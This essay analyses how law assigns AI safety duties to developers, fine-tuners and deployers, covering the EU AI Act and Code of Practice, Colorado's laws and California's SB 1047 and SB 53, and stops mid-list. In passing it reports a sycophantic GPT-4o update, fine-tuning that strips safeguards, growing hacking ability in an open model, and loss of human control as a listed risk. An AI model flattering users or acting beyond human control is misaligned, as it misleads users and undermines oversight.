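Kimi K3 became much better at exploiting software through post-training alone, and companies other than the original developer can also train a published model further. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines what the law should require of these companies. It defines a "downstream developer" as anyone who fine-tunes another company's model or changes it in other ways, such as by attaching tools, so the term covers downstream modifiers and many application providers.

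Many developers and organisations use or adapt existing foundation models. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them seemingly modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023.

A modification can weaken the developer's safeguards, deliberately or by accident. It can also make the model more capable, which is usually the purpose but may help criminals as well. Williams and colleagues cite a survey in which most techniques for improving finished models raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Yet Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modification had caused harm, perhaps because the connection is difficult to prove. The case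 for regulating modifiers therefore rests mainly on the harm they could cause.

Williams and colleagues compare three policies, which governments could combine.

| Policy | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers | The regulator can act directly against a dangerous modification | Modifiers are numerous, often small, and may know little about the original model |
| Make developers guard against modification | Developers are few and well funded, and many already monitor or restrict changes | They cannot predict every change, and most controls fail once the weights are public |
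| Rely on liability law and voluntary guidance | Liability can cover risks that nobody thought to list | It applies only after harm, and small firms may ignore guidance |

Regulating only developers would also leave a loophole, because a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules forbid. Relying only on liability has a different weakness for developers than for modifiers, because a modifier may foresee a harm more easily than the original developer could. For example, a firm that trains a model further on clinical notes knows that people will use the result in medicine.

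Williams and colleagues recommend that governments begin with voluntary guidance. When a government imposes safety duties on developers, it should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to guard against dangerous changes where feasible. Governments should meanwhile track harm from modified models and regulate those who modify them if these measures prove inadequate.

Even then, the rules would cover only modifiers of models that the law already regulates. They would apply only if the modifier knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards or had another reason to believe its changes could create an unacceptable risk. The modifier would then have to register with the authorities and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had reduced the risk.

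This plan puts most of the work on the companies with the most money and expertise. It deals less well with a firm that weakens the safeguards without realising it. Such a firm did not act knowingly, and may have had no reason to suspect a problem if it never tested the modified model. Microsoft's word "identified" had the same defect. Williams and colleagues partly address this by letting regulators list warning signs, such as an explicit warning from the developer or a large amount of extra training. A duty to rerun the developer's safety tests after fine-tuning would cover more cases. It would not have to cost much if developers supplied the tests, which Williams and colleagues suggest as voluntary guidance.

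### When a European company becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, and a company's actions can change its role. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. Suppose a hospital buys a general chatbot and uses it to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so the hospital becomes the system's provider and must manage its risks, test it and document it.

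This follows the least-cost principle in one respect, since the hospital chose the use and could have chosen otherwise. But the hospital did not build the chatbot and may not know its weaknesses. Article 25 therefore requires the original provider to cooperate and supply information and technical access, unless the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. This protection is rather weak, because a sentence in the terms of use could remove the duty. The article also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and help the suppliers will give.

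Article 53 requires the model's developer to give application providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data. Error rates are not on the list. The maker of a medicines assistant could argue that frequent dosing errors are a "limitation" the developer must disclose, but it could not cite the annex to demand a figure.

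These documentation duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless the model poses systemic risk. Users of an open model can test it themselves, which partly makes up for the missing documentation, but they can't see tests the developer ran and never published.

### The one-third threshold

A company that fine-tunes a model may also become the provider of a new *model*, with Article 53 duties of its own. The Act does not specify how much modification this takes, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore supply a test. A modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission asks whether

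m > T/3,

where m is the amount of computation used for the modification and T the amount used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate T, it uses a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its modification.

The next table assumes that fine-tuning takes 1% of the original computation, in line with the costs that Williams and colleagues report.

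| Operations used to train the original (T) | Operations that make a modifier a provider | Fine-tuning at 1% of T | Would a modification of 10²⁴ operations count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | over 3.3 × 10²³ | 10²² | Yes |
| 10²⁵ | over 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | No |
| 10²⁶ | over 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | No |

Ordinary fine-tuning therefore uses about 3% of the amount that would make the modifier a provider. If a model cost €300 million to train, a company could spend nearly €100 million on modifying it without becoming a provider. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson explained the policy by saying that many European businesses modify existing models, and that small changes should not unduly burden them.

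The threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, and a company can usually calculate whether it has crossed it, but it is a poor measure of risk. The last column of the table shows that the same modification crosses the threshold for a small model but not for a large one, although changes to the more capable model are probably more dangerous. A modification that weakens safeguards or improves capabilities may also need very little computation. If a technique improves a model trained with 10²⁵ operations as much as a fivefold increase in training would have, it is equivalent to an extra 4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 12 times the threshold.

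Modifications can also add up while each stays below the threshold. If one company modifies a model using 30% of the original computation, and another then modifies the result using the same amount, neither becomes a provider. A company might also cross the threshold by using more than a third of T to teach a model Finnish and Estonian, without making it noticeably more dangerous.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the threshold does not apply to the original developer, because anything it later does to its own model belongs to the same model's lifecycle. Under this reading, Moonshot remains responsible for Kimi K3.1 Pro however much training it added to K3. If another company had done the same training, its duties would depend on how much computation it used, even though the model's hacking score would have risen by the same amount.

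The Commission could correct some of this by relying on its broader test of "significant change". The guidelines are not binding, and CMS calls the one-third threshold "an indicative rule of thumb". But the European Commission's *General FAQ* is more rigid, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed it. The Commission could also add a second trigger, proposed by Williams and colleagues, for anyone who knowingly weakens a model's safeguards. They also suggest a fixed limit on computation, perhaps a tenth of the amount at which original models become regulated. If regulation began at 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be 10²⁴ however large the original model was.

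### Colorado's two attempts to divide responsibility

In 2024 Colorado passed a law, SB 24-205, that required developers and deployers of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. It covered systems that make, or substantially influence, important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Developers were responsible only for risks arising from a system's intended and contracted uses. Deployers' duty did not have that limit, since they decide how to use the system, and they also had to assess its effects every year.

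The law never took effect. The AI company xAI sued to block it, and in April 2026 the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that a federal magistrate judge then suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
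|---|---|---|
| Developer | Take reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination from intended and contracted uses | Tell deployers the intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations, and how to use and check the system |
| Deployer | Take reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination, and assess the system every year | Tell people about the system, explain unfavourable decisions within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable |

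The new law therefore replaces a duty to take care with duties to disclose. Those duties cover only "known" limitations, not reasonably foreseeable ones, so a developer has less reason to test its system for bias.

Existing laws against discrimination still apply. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a court that finds unlawful discrimination divides the fault between developer and deployer. If a rejected job applicant wins $100,000 and the developer was 30% at fault, the developer's share is $30,000. But the developer owes nothing under this provision if it had not intended, marketed or configured the system for the way the employer used it. For example, an employer that used shift-planning software to choose new staff would bear that liability alone.

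Most foundation model developers can probably avoid being covered by the law. It exempts general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for these decisions and a use policy forbids such use. It also exempts a company whose component ends up in a decision-making system without the company's "actual knowledge". A developer that never asks what its customers build is therefore more likely to be exempt than one that does, even though developers are often better placed than small employers to test for bias.

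How strictly Colorado will enforce the law is uncertain. The attorney general published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026, with a letter promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations.

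### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor every user or correct every copy. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model exist when its developer publishes a correction for a serious fault. If users correct 90% of them, 1,000 faulty copies remain, and anyone who wants to exploit the fault will keep one. The UK AI Security Institute describes the growing hacking abilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

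Open release also gives people downstream more power to prevent harm. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, keep patients' data there and decide when to change versions. Williams and colleagues note that a modifier with the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its changes than one that works through the developer's servers. This helps a hospital with skilled engineers, but it doesn't protect against a modifier who wants the model to be dangerous.

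Companies that host open models for others can still monitor and suspend their own customers. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires some of these companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use such agreements to require monitoring. Organisations that use the model only internally do not need an agreement, and a criminal running a private copy would ignore the licence.

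Under the least-cost principle, the developer's responsibility for an open model therefore depends on the type of harm. For wrong doses, the hospital and the application provider can still add checks after release, so the developer mainly needs to give them good information. For help with cyberattacks, the people running the model may be the attackers, so the developer has to act before it publishes the weights. If it can't reduce the danger enough by then, the remaining precaution is not to publish the weights.

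### Contracts that move the cost to smaller firms

Companies can use contracts to change who pays, whatever the law requires. A firm that builds on a large developer's model often has to accept the developer's standard terms. These may include an indemnity clause, under which one company promises to cover the other's liability.

Suppose a model's dosing errors will cost 200 small application providers €10,000 each in damages, and the developer could prevent the errors for €500,000. If the developer had to bear the €2 million loss, it would fix the model. If its contracts leave the loss with the providers, it saves €500,000 by doing nothing. The providers would gain by paying for the fix together, at €2,500 each, but they would first have to learn about the fault, find one another and persuade the developer to cooperate.

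A small firm's promise to indemnify the developer may also be worth very little. A start-up with €100,000 in assets can pay at most €100,000 of a €2 million claim. The injured patient is not a party to that contract and can still sue the developer where the law allows it. One family, for example, sued Google as a component maker over Character.AI's chatbot. Under Article 15 of the EU's Product Liability Directive, a contract cannot limit what a company owes the injured person, though the companies can still agree between themselves who bears the cost.

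Indemnities make sense when the party that pays is the one that could have prevented the harm. If a large hospital group turns off a safety check against the developer's instructions, it is reasonable for the group to cover the developer's losses. Colorado's new law similarly voids any clause that would shield a developer or deployer from damages for its own part in unlawful discrimination. A developer can still enforce such a clause if it made the required disclosures and the customer used the system in a way the developer never intended or marketed. But the ban covers only discrimination claims, so a Colorado start-up that sells a medicines assistant could still have to cover the developer's losses from a wrong dose.

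## What the European Union decided: the AI Act and its Code of Practice

European legislators kept the words "reasonably foreseeable" in the AI Act, but applied them to far fewer developers than the Parliament's draft Article 28b would have. Article 55 of the final Act requires the developers of the most capable foundation models to manage certain large-scale risks. Article 9 requires the providers of high-risk systems to manage those systems' risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, details how a developer can comply with Article 55.

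### Systemic risk and Article 55

Article 55 covers only systemic risks. Under Article 3(65), such a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must be able to spread at scale along the deployment chain and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, safety, public security, public health or society at large.

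Foreseeability therefore helps determine which risks a developer has to deal with. A developer can't dismiss a risk because nobody has been hurt yet. But the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities excludes many easily foreseeable harms. Small, old models also give wrong medicine doses, so that risk is probably not specific to the most advanced models, whereas expert help with designing a pathogen probably is. The Act addresses wrong doses mainly through its rules for high-risk systems, and the Product Liability Directive covers compensation for patients.

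The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties that follow under Article 55: the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce "possible systemic risks", track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its equipment secure. Microsoft had wanted the law to cover "identified" risks, a much narrower category. A developer that ran no tests could not argue that its duties had never begun, because testing is one of them.

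### The limit in Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, and to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Unlike Article 55, it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information.

This limit depends on what the provider can control, much like the recital on helping customers that Microsoft proposed in 2023. It excludes fewer risks than it seems to, because providing information counts as a way of reducing risk. Suppose a company sells a system that ranks emergency patients, and a hospital stops having nurses check the rankings. The company can't make the hospital restore the check, but it can warn that the rankings need checking and state how often they are wrong. The company therefore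 still has to consider what happens when nobody checks them.

### Six disputes over the Code

Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) dates the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) to 19 December 2024 and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) to 11 March 2025. The final rules on systemic risk are in a separate chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*.

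Microsoft sent the German government a paper on each draft, and both papers appear in the German parliament's lobby register. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, from February 2025, Microsoft asked for measures that were "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* followed in April. The table compares six of the disputed measures with the final text.

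| Dispute | Draft measure | Microsoft's objection | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering hours | Targets for the share of staff time spent on safety testing and research | They would lock in current methods and discourage automation | No fixed shares, but adequate staff, time and computing |
| Six-monthly reports | Review the company's safety framework every six months | Unrelated to risk, and a source of redundant paperwork | Review it yearly, or sooner if there is reason to; some reports remain six-monthly |
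| External evaluators | Outside assessment before release in specified cases, and outside access afterwards | It should be optional, since few experts are qualified | Required before release, with two exceptions |
| Near misses | Reporting encouraged in the second draft and, by Microsoft's account, required in the third | Unclear in scope, and beyond what the Act requires | No separate reports, but developers must take near misses into account |
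| Harmful manipulation | On the list of risks that every signatory must assess | It depends on the system and is hard to measure in a model | Still on the list |
| System-level testing | Test the model inside systems, and make licensees do the same | The Act already regulates systems separately | Test under expected conditions of use, with no duty to make licensees test |

Microsoft's clearest success was on engineering hours. For the most serious risks, the second draft suggested that developers spend 75% as many hours drawing out a model's abilities in tests as they spend on their largest non-safety project. It also suggested that large developers devote 10% of their research hours to exploratory safety research. The drafters called these figures preliminary, but the main text also committed developers to "roughly matching" the effort they put into leading non-safety research.

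A target like this is easy to manipulate. If the largest project takes 100,000 hours, the developer has to spend 75,000 on testing. By splitting the project into two equal parts, it could cut the target to 37,500 without changing anything else. Microsoft's point about automation is also fair, since a developer that automated its tests and needed only 30,000 hours would miss the 75,000-hour target while testing just as much. The third draft dropped all such numerical indicators. Its drafters explained that the indicator for exploratory research was "vulnerable to specification gaming", so they did what Microsoft wanted partly for a different reason. They had also received 336 submissions on the second draft, so it is hard to say how much Microsoft's paper contributed.

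The change to six-monthly reports was a compromise. A developer must still update its report on each of its most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is at least as safe as a model that has already passed. These exceptions remove most of the redundant paperwork. A developer must also update the report if changes in how people use the model seriously undermine the report's conclusions. This covers risks that grow while the model stays the same, as when more people began asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

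Microsoft mostly failed to get its way on external evaluators. It pointed out that a recital of the Act allows internal or external testing, but the final chapter requires both before release, with two exceptions. The first is for models similar to, or safer than, a model already judged safe. The second is for developers that search early and still find no qualified evaluator, for example after keeping a public call open for 20 business days. The shortage of experts, which Microsoft had also cited in 2023, can thus excuse a developer from using an outside evaluator, but the developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

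In February, Microsoft had also objected to giving outsiders "non-restrictive" access after release. It did not mention that the draft made this access subject to rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse. The final chapter drops the phrase but is more specific about what some evaluators should get: free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

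In the pharmacist example, the pharmacist catches 99 of 100 wrong doses and the last one kills a patient. Under the compromise on near misses, the developer has to report the death as a serious incident once it knows that its model was involved, but it does not have to report the other 99 errors separately. If its monitoring has revealed a pattern of such errors, the report on the death should include it. Near misses can also oblige a developer to review its framework or update its report on a model. This is sensible because near misses are useful evidence of what might happen next, but separate reports on every one could overwhelm a regulator.

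Microsoft had a reasonable point about manipulation. A chatbot that remembers a user's worries can manipulate that person more easily than the model alone could, and memory is often part of the system built around the model. But a developer can still test how persuasive its model is, and the Act's ban on manipulative AI practices, which Microsoft thought already covered the problem, does not require such tests. The final chapter narrowed the risk somewhat, to the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers.

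Microsoft overstated the second draft's requirement for system-level testing, describing it as a duty to test all existing and future deployment scenarios relevant to a risk. The draft asked developers to consider systems they planned to build themselves. Developers that only licensed or published their models would have had to require licensees to do the testing, through their licence terms. That would have been a heavy burden for a developer with thousands of customers, and impossible to enforce against everyone who downloads an open model. The final chapter dropped this requirement.

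### Risk identification, scenarios and acceptance criteria

A developer that signs the Safety and Security chapter first writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risks across its models. It then carries out a full assessment of each model before release.

The assessment starts with identifying risks. Every signatory has to include four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
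- loss of human control over a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The developer also has to look for risks beyond the four listed, using research, past incidents, information about similar models and warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The four listed risks count as identified even if the developer has found no sign of them, so it has much less incentive to avoid looking than it would have had under Microsoft's 2023 wording. It still has some room to overlook risks that aren't on the list.

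For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. For example, a novice with access to a laboratory might ask the model why an attempt to grow a pathogen keeps failing. The developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

The developer then gathers evidence from sources such as incident databases and expert interviews, and tests the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody expected. The testers must also be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the criminals in the scenario would be, since poor prompts can make a dangerous model seem harmless. Finally, the developer estimates how likely and how serious the harm is, though a rating such as "moderate" is enough.

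The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four listed risks, it has to define measurable levels based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin. As an invented example, suppose a developer will not release a model without extra safeguards if more than 30% of novices can complete a practice laboratory task with its help. In its tests, 24% succeed. Adding a margin of 10 percentage points for better prompts and later improvements brings the result to 34%, so the developer has to add the safeguards.

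The main weakness of this step is that the developer chooses the 30% limit. Under the second draft, companies were asked to put their levels on a common scale where possible. The third draft removed this because it conflicted with the freedom to define levels in different ways. Two developers with equally capable models can therefore set different limits, and one may release a model that the other would hold back. Each has to justify its limits to the AI Office, which can compare them.

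### Mitigation and monitoring

A developer that has signed the chapter may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model's release or withdraw it, and then repeat the assessment. It can choose the safeguards, but they must be robust enough against people who try to defeat them, given how it releases the model. The chapter's examples include filtering the training data (as Moonshot did), teaching the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted customers.

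Before release, the developer also sends the AI Office a report on the model, though the office can allow a short delay. In it, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer be acceptable. For example, a developer might write that its conclusion about cyberattacks depends on the model having no direct access to other companies' networks. If a customer later gives the model that access, the developer can't easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable, and it must update the report if the change seriously undermines its conclusion.

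The same rule applies to updates to the model itself. If a deliberate change would seriously undermine the earlier conclusions, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the update. It is uncertain whether this would have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. The chapter mentions public mental health as a possible concern, but OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and might have decided that no new assessment was needed.

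After release, the developer monitors the model, for instance through user feedback and privacy-preserving logs, and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health or property. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the Claude Opus 4.6 incident. If the five-day rule applied to such a case, the five days would start only after Anthropic noticed. A developer could therefore meet every deadline despite poor monitoring, so the AI Office would have to check the monitoring as well.

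### What the recitals add

The recitals explain how to read the chapter's commitments. Recital (b) states that the chapter applies to models and not to systems, but that developers should consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the design of the surrounding system, "other software into which the model may be integrated", and the computing power available when the model runs, because these affect what the model does and how well its safeguards work. The third draft already contained a similar recital, although Microsoft had asked a month earlier for a code limited to model-level measures.

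More concretely, an appendix requires developers to test a model with software and tools like those it will probably have in use. They base this on the uses they are planning or considering, and on how people already use similar models, "if such integrations are known" to them. So the detailed rule depends partly on what a developer knows, while the recital refers to what it could foresee. Developers must also gather information about the market and similar models, which reduces this difference because a developer that does so properly will know about most common uses.

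Recital (c) deals with proportionality. Developers should examine serious risks more closely and document them in more detail, and they need not repeat assessments that are still valid. For example, a developer does not have to guard a model's weights under the chapter if anyone can already download a more capable model. The third draft also called for more thorough work where a model was more uncertain or the developer lacked expertise. The final recital leaves this out, which is a pity, because a developer that understands a risk poorly is the most likely to rate it as low. The safety margin partly makes up for this because it has to reflect uncertainty.

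Under recital (f), if a developer can show that a more efficient method gives equal or better safety, others should recognise the method as progress and consider adopting it. This would suit a developer that replaces a large team of human testers with automated tests that find more faults. The recital would be much harder to apply to safeguards against biological weapons, because nobody can compare how many attacks two methods have prevented. It does not say that a developer with a better method may ignore the chapter's commitments. The security rules, however, expressly let developers replace many of the listed precautions with others that achieve the same objective.

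### Mostly a risk-management duty

The second draft described its approach to safeguards as "outcome-based", meaning that it did not require a fixed set of safeguards, which could become outdated or even counterproductive. But it did not set a required level of safety either. The final chapter also does neither, so it is mainly a risk-management duty, although it contains all four forms of duty.

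| Form | Example in the final chapter |
|---|---|
| Outcome-based | Protect the model's weights from threats that include a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million |
| Prescriptive | Have an independent outside evaluator test the model before release, unless an exception applies |
| Risk-management | Identify systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce them if they are not |
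| Disclosure | Give the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release |

The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise calls the Code a "very comprehensive risk management text". The security example comes closest to a measurable outcome, because a developer can hire skilled hackers and see whether they get in. The rule that systemic risks must be acceptable has no similar test, because the developer decides what "acceptable" means.

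The prescriptive parts mostly concern how developers check and report their work, not how they build their models. A regulator can easily see whether an outside evaluator took part, even if it can't judge whether a training method is safe. Microsoft's general complaint about prescriptive rules therefore applied more strongly to the second draft, which specified shares of engineering hours, than it would to the final text.

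### Who signed, and the criticism from both sides

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Mistral and Microsoft signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

CSET says signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. The chapter is more cautious, stating that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, but not immunity. Meta has to meet the same Article 55 duties for any model they cover, and to show its compliance in some other way.

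Developers' main fear during the drafting was that outside assessment would in practice become an approval process. In response, the drafters had developers submit their reports when they released a model, not before, and let them disagree with their assessors. The final chapter still has no approval step. A developer can release a model over an evaluator's objection, but it must explain whether and how the evaluator's work influenced its decision.

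Other participants wanted stricter outside testing. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, an AI Frontiers article supporting the final Code, argues that its evaluation rule addresses an old complaint about companies "grading their own homework". The rule addresses it only partly, because the developer still picks the evaluator. The chapter requires evaluators to be financially independent and the developer to justify its choice, but having a regulator assign evaluators would do more to keep developers from choosing lenient ones.

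Critics also said that the Code covers too few risks. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected that the third draft made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The second draft had required every signatory to assess large-scale illegal discrimination. In the final version, discrimination is only an example that developers must consider when they look for further risks. A developer could decide that discrimination by its model isn't a systemic risk, perhaps because less advanced models discriminate too. That may be a correct reading of Article 3(65), but people harmed by a biased model would then depend on the rules for high-risk systems.

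### The Digital Omnibus and the Commission's powers

Most of the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 9, were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus of 2026, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The hospital that uses a general chatbot to rank emergency patients will therefore not be subject to Article 9 until December 2027.

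The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55, so Microsoft's argument about system-level testing is weaker for now. Microsoft said developers could leave these risks to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but until those rules apply, the developer's tests may be the only ones the Act requires. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, still cover some of these systems.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can now request information, demand access to models and have them recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

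The AI Office will most easily prove violations in which a developer missed a required step, such as by never sending a report or by skipping an outside evaluation without a valid reason. It will have more trouble showing that a developer should have identified another risk or set a stricter limit, because it would have to argue about what a careful developer would have foreseen. An injured person has to do much the same in a negligence case, but the AI Office can demand the developer's test results before anyone is hurt.

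Signatories are still working out what some of the commitments mean in practice. They meet in a taskforce run by the Commission. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the taskforce's third meeting discussed how to predict when models will reach higher capability levels and identify manipulation scenarios. If the taskforce agrees on common methods, the AI Office will have a firmer standard for judging developers' forecasts. But it should be careful not to rely on those methods too heavily, because the companies it supervises will have helped to write them.

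## What American legislatures decided: duties of care, disclosure and audits

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, a duty close to the one in negligence law. After the governor vetoed it, California and New York instead adopted laws that mainly require a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, but some bills before it would go much further than either state has.

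### The duty of care in SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing. It would have required developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. A critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

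"Reasonable care" in SB 1047 depends on what is foreseeable, as it does in negligence law, so a developer could not have escaped the duty by failing to test. The duty was not entirely new, because Californians are already liable for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* notes. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe the bill as either creating legal duties or spelling out existing ones. The bill would also have let the state attorney general sue.

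The duty extended to modified copies, so if somebody downloaded a model and spent $10,000 removing its safeguards, the original developer still had to have taken reasonable care against what the altered copy might do. Responsibility passed to the modifier only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, that is 3% of the original computation, whereas the European Commission's one-third test would require 11 times as much. California's fixed limit would have made more modifiers of the largest models responsible for their changes than the Commission's test would, while leaving the developer responsible for cheap, foreseeable ones.

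The bill's other requirements were more specific. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down before they began training it. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also lists annual audits and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the shutdown rule applied only to models the developer directly controlled. A company could have complied while thousands of downloaded copies kept running, so the duty of care mattered most for those copies.

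### Objections and the veto

Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher and start-up founder, objected most directly to liability for misuse. She argued in a Fortune op-ed that developers cannot predict every possible use of a model and would become defensive if the law held them liable for misuse. OpenAI objected more generally that the bill would stifle innovation and drive talented people out of California, according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*.

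Li's point is true of uses in general, but the bill did not require developers to predict every use. It covered a few kinds of catastrophe that AI companies were already discussing. California Compute quotes an open letter in which current and former employees of leading AI companies called it "feasible and appropriate" for these companies to test for severe harms and add reasonable safeguards. The letter is good evidence that developers could foresee the danger, but it is less helpful on how much care was enough, since in 2024 there was little settled practice for a court to use as a standard.

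Newsom gave different reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. According to Fortune (2024), he wanted a future bill to focus on high-risk deployments, and asked a group led by Li to propose guardrails.

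These criticisms imply opposite changes to the bill, since covering dangerous small models would broaden it and exempting basic functions would narrow it. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi did not believe that Newsom really vetoed the bill for being too narrow. California Compute responds that the state could have passed the bill and widened it later.

A rule based on deployment could satisfy both criticisms for uses like emergency triage, where a hospital's choice creates much of the risk. It would do little about a person who uses an ordinary chatbot at home to plan a biological attack, because nobody would have classified the home as high-risk beforehand and there is no deployer to check the output.

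### SB 53 and "foreseeable and material" risk

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Like the vetoed bill, it does not consider where a model is deployed and relies on a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. It differs mainly in what developers have to do.

The strictest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with models above that threshold and annual revenue over $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk. It must cover, among other things, how they decide whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors and how they protect model weights. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

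SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
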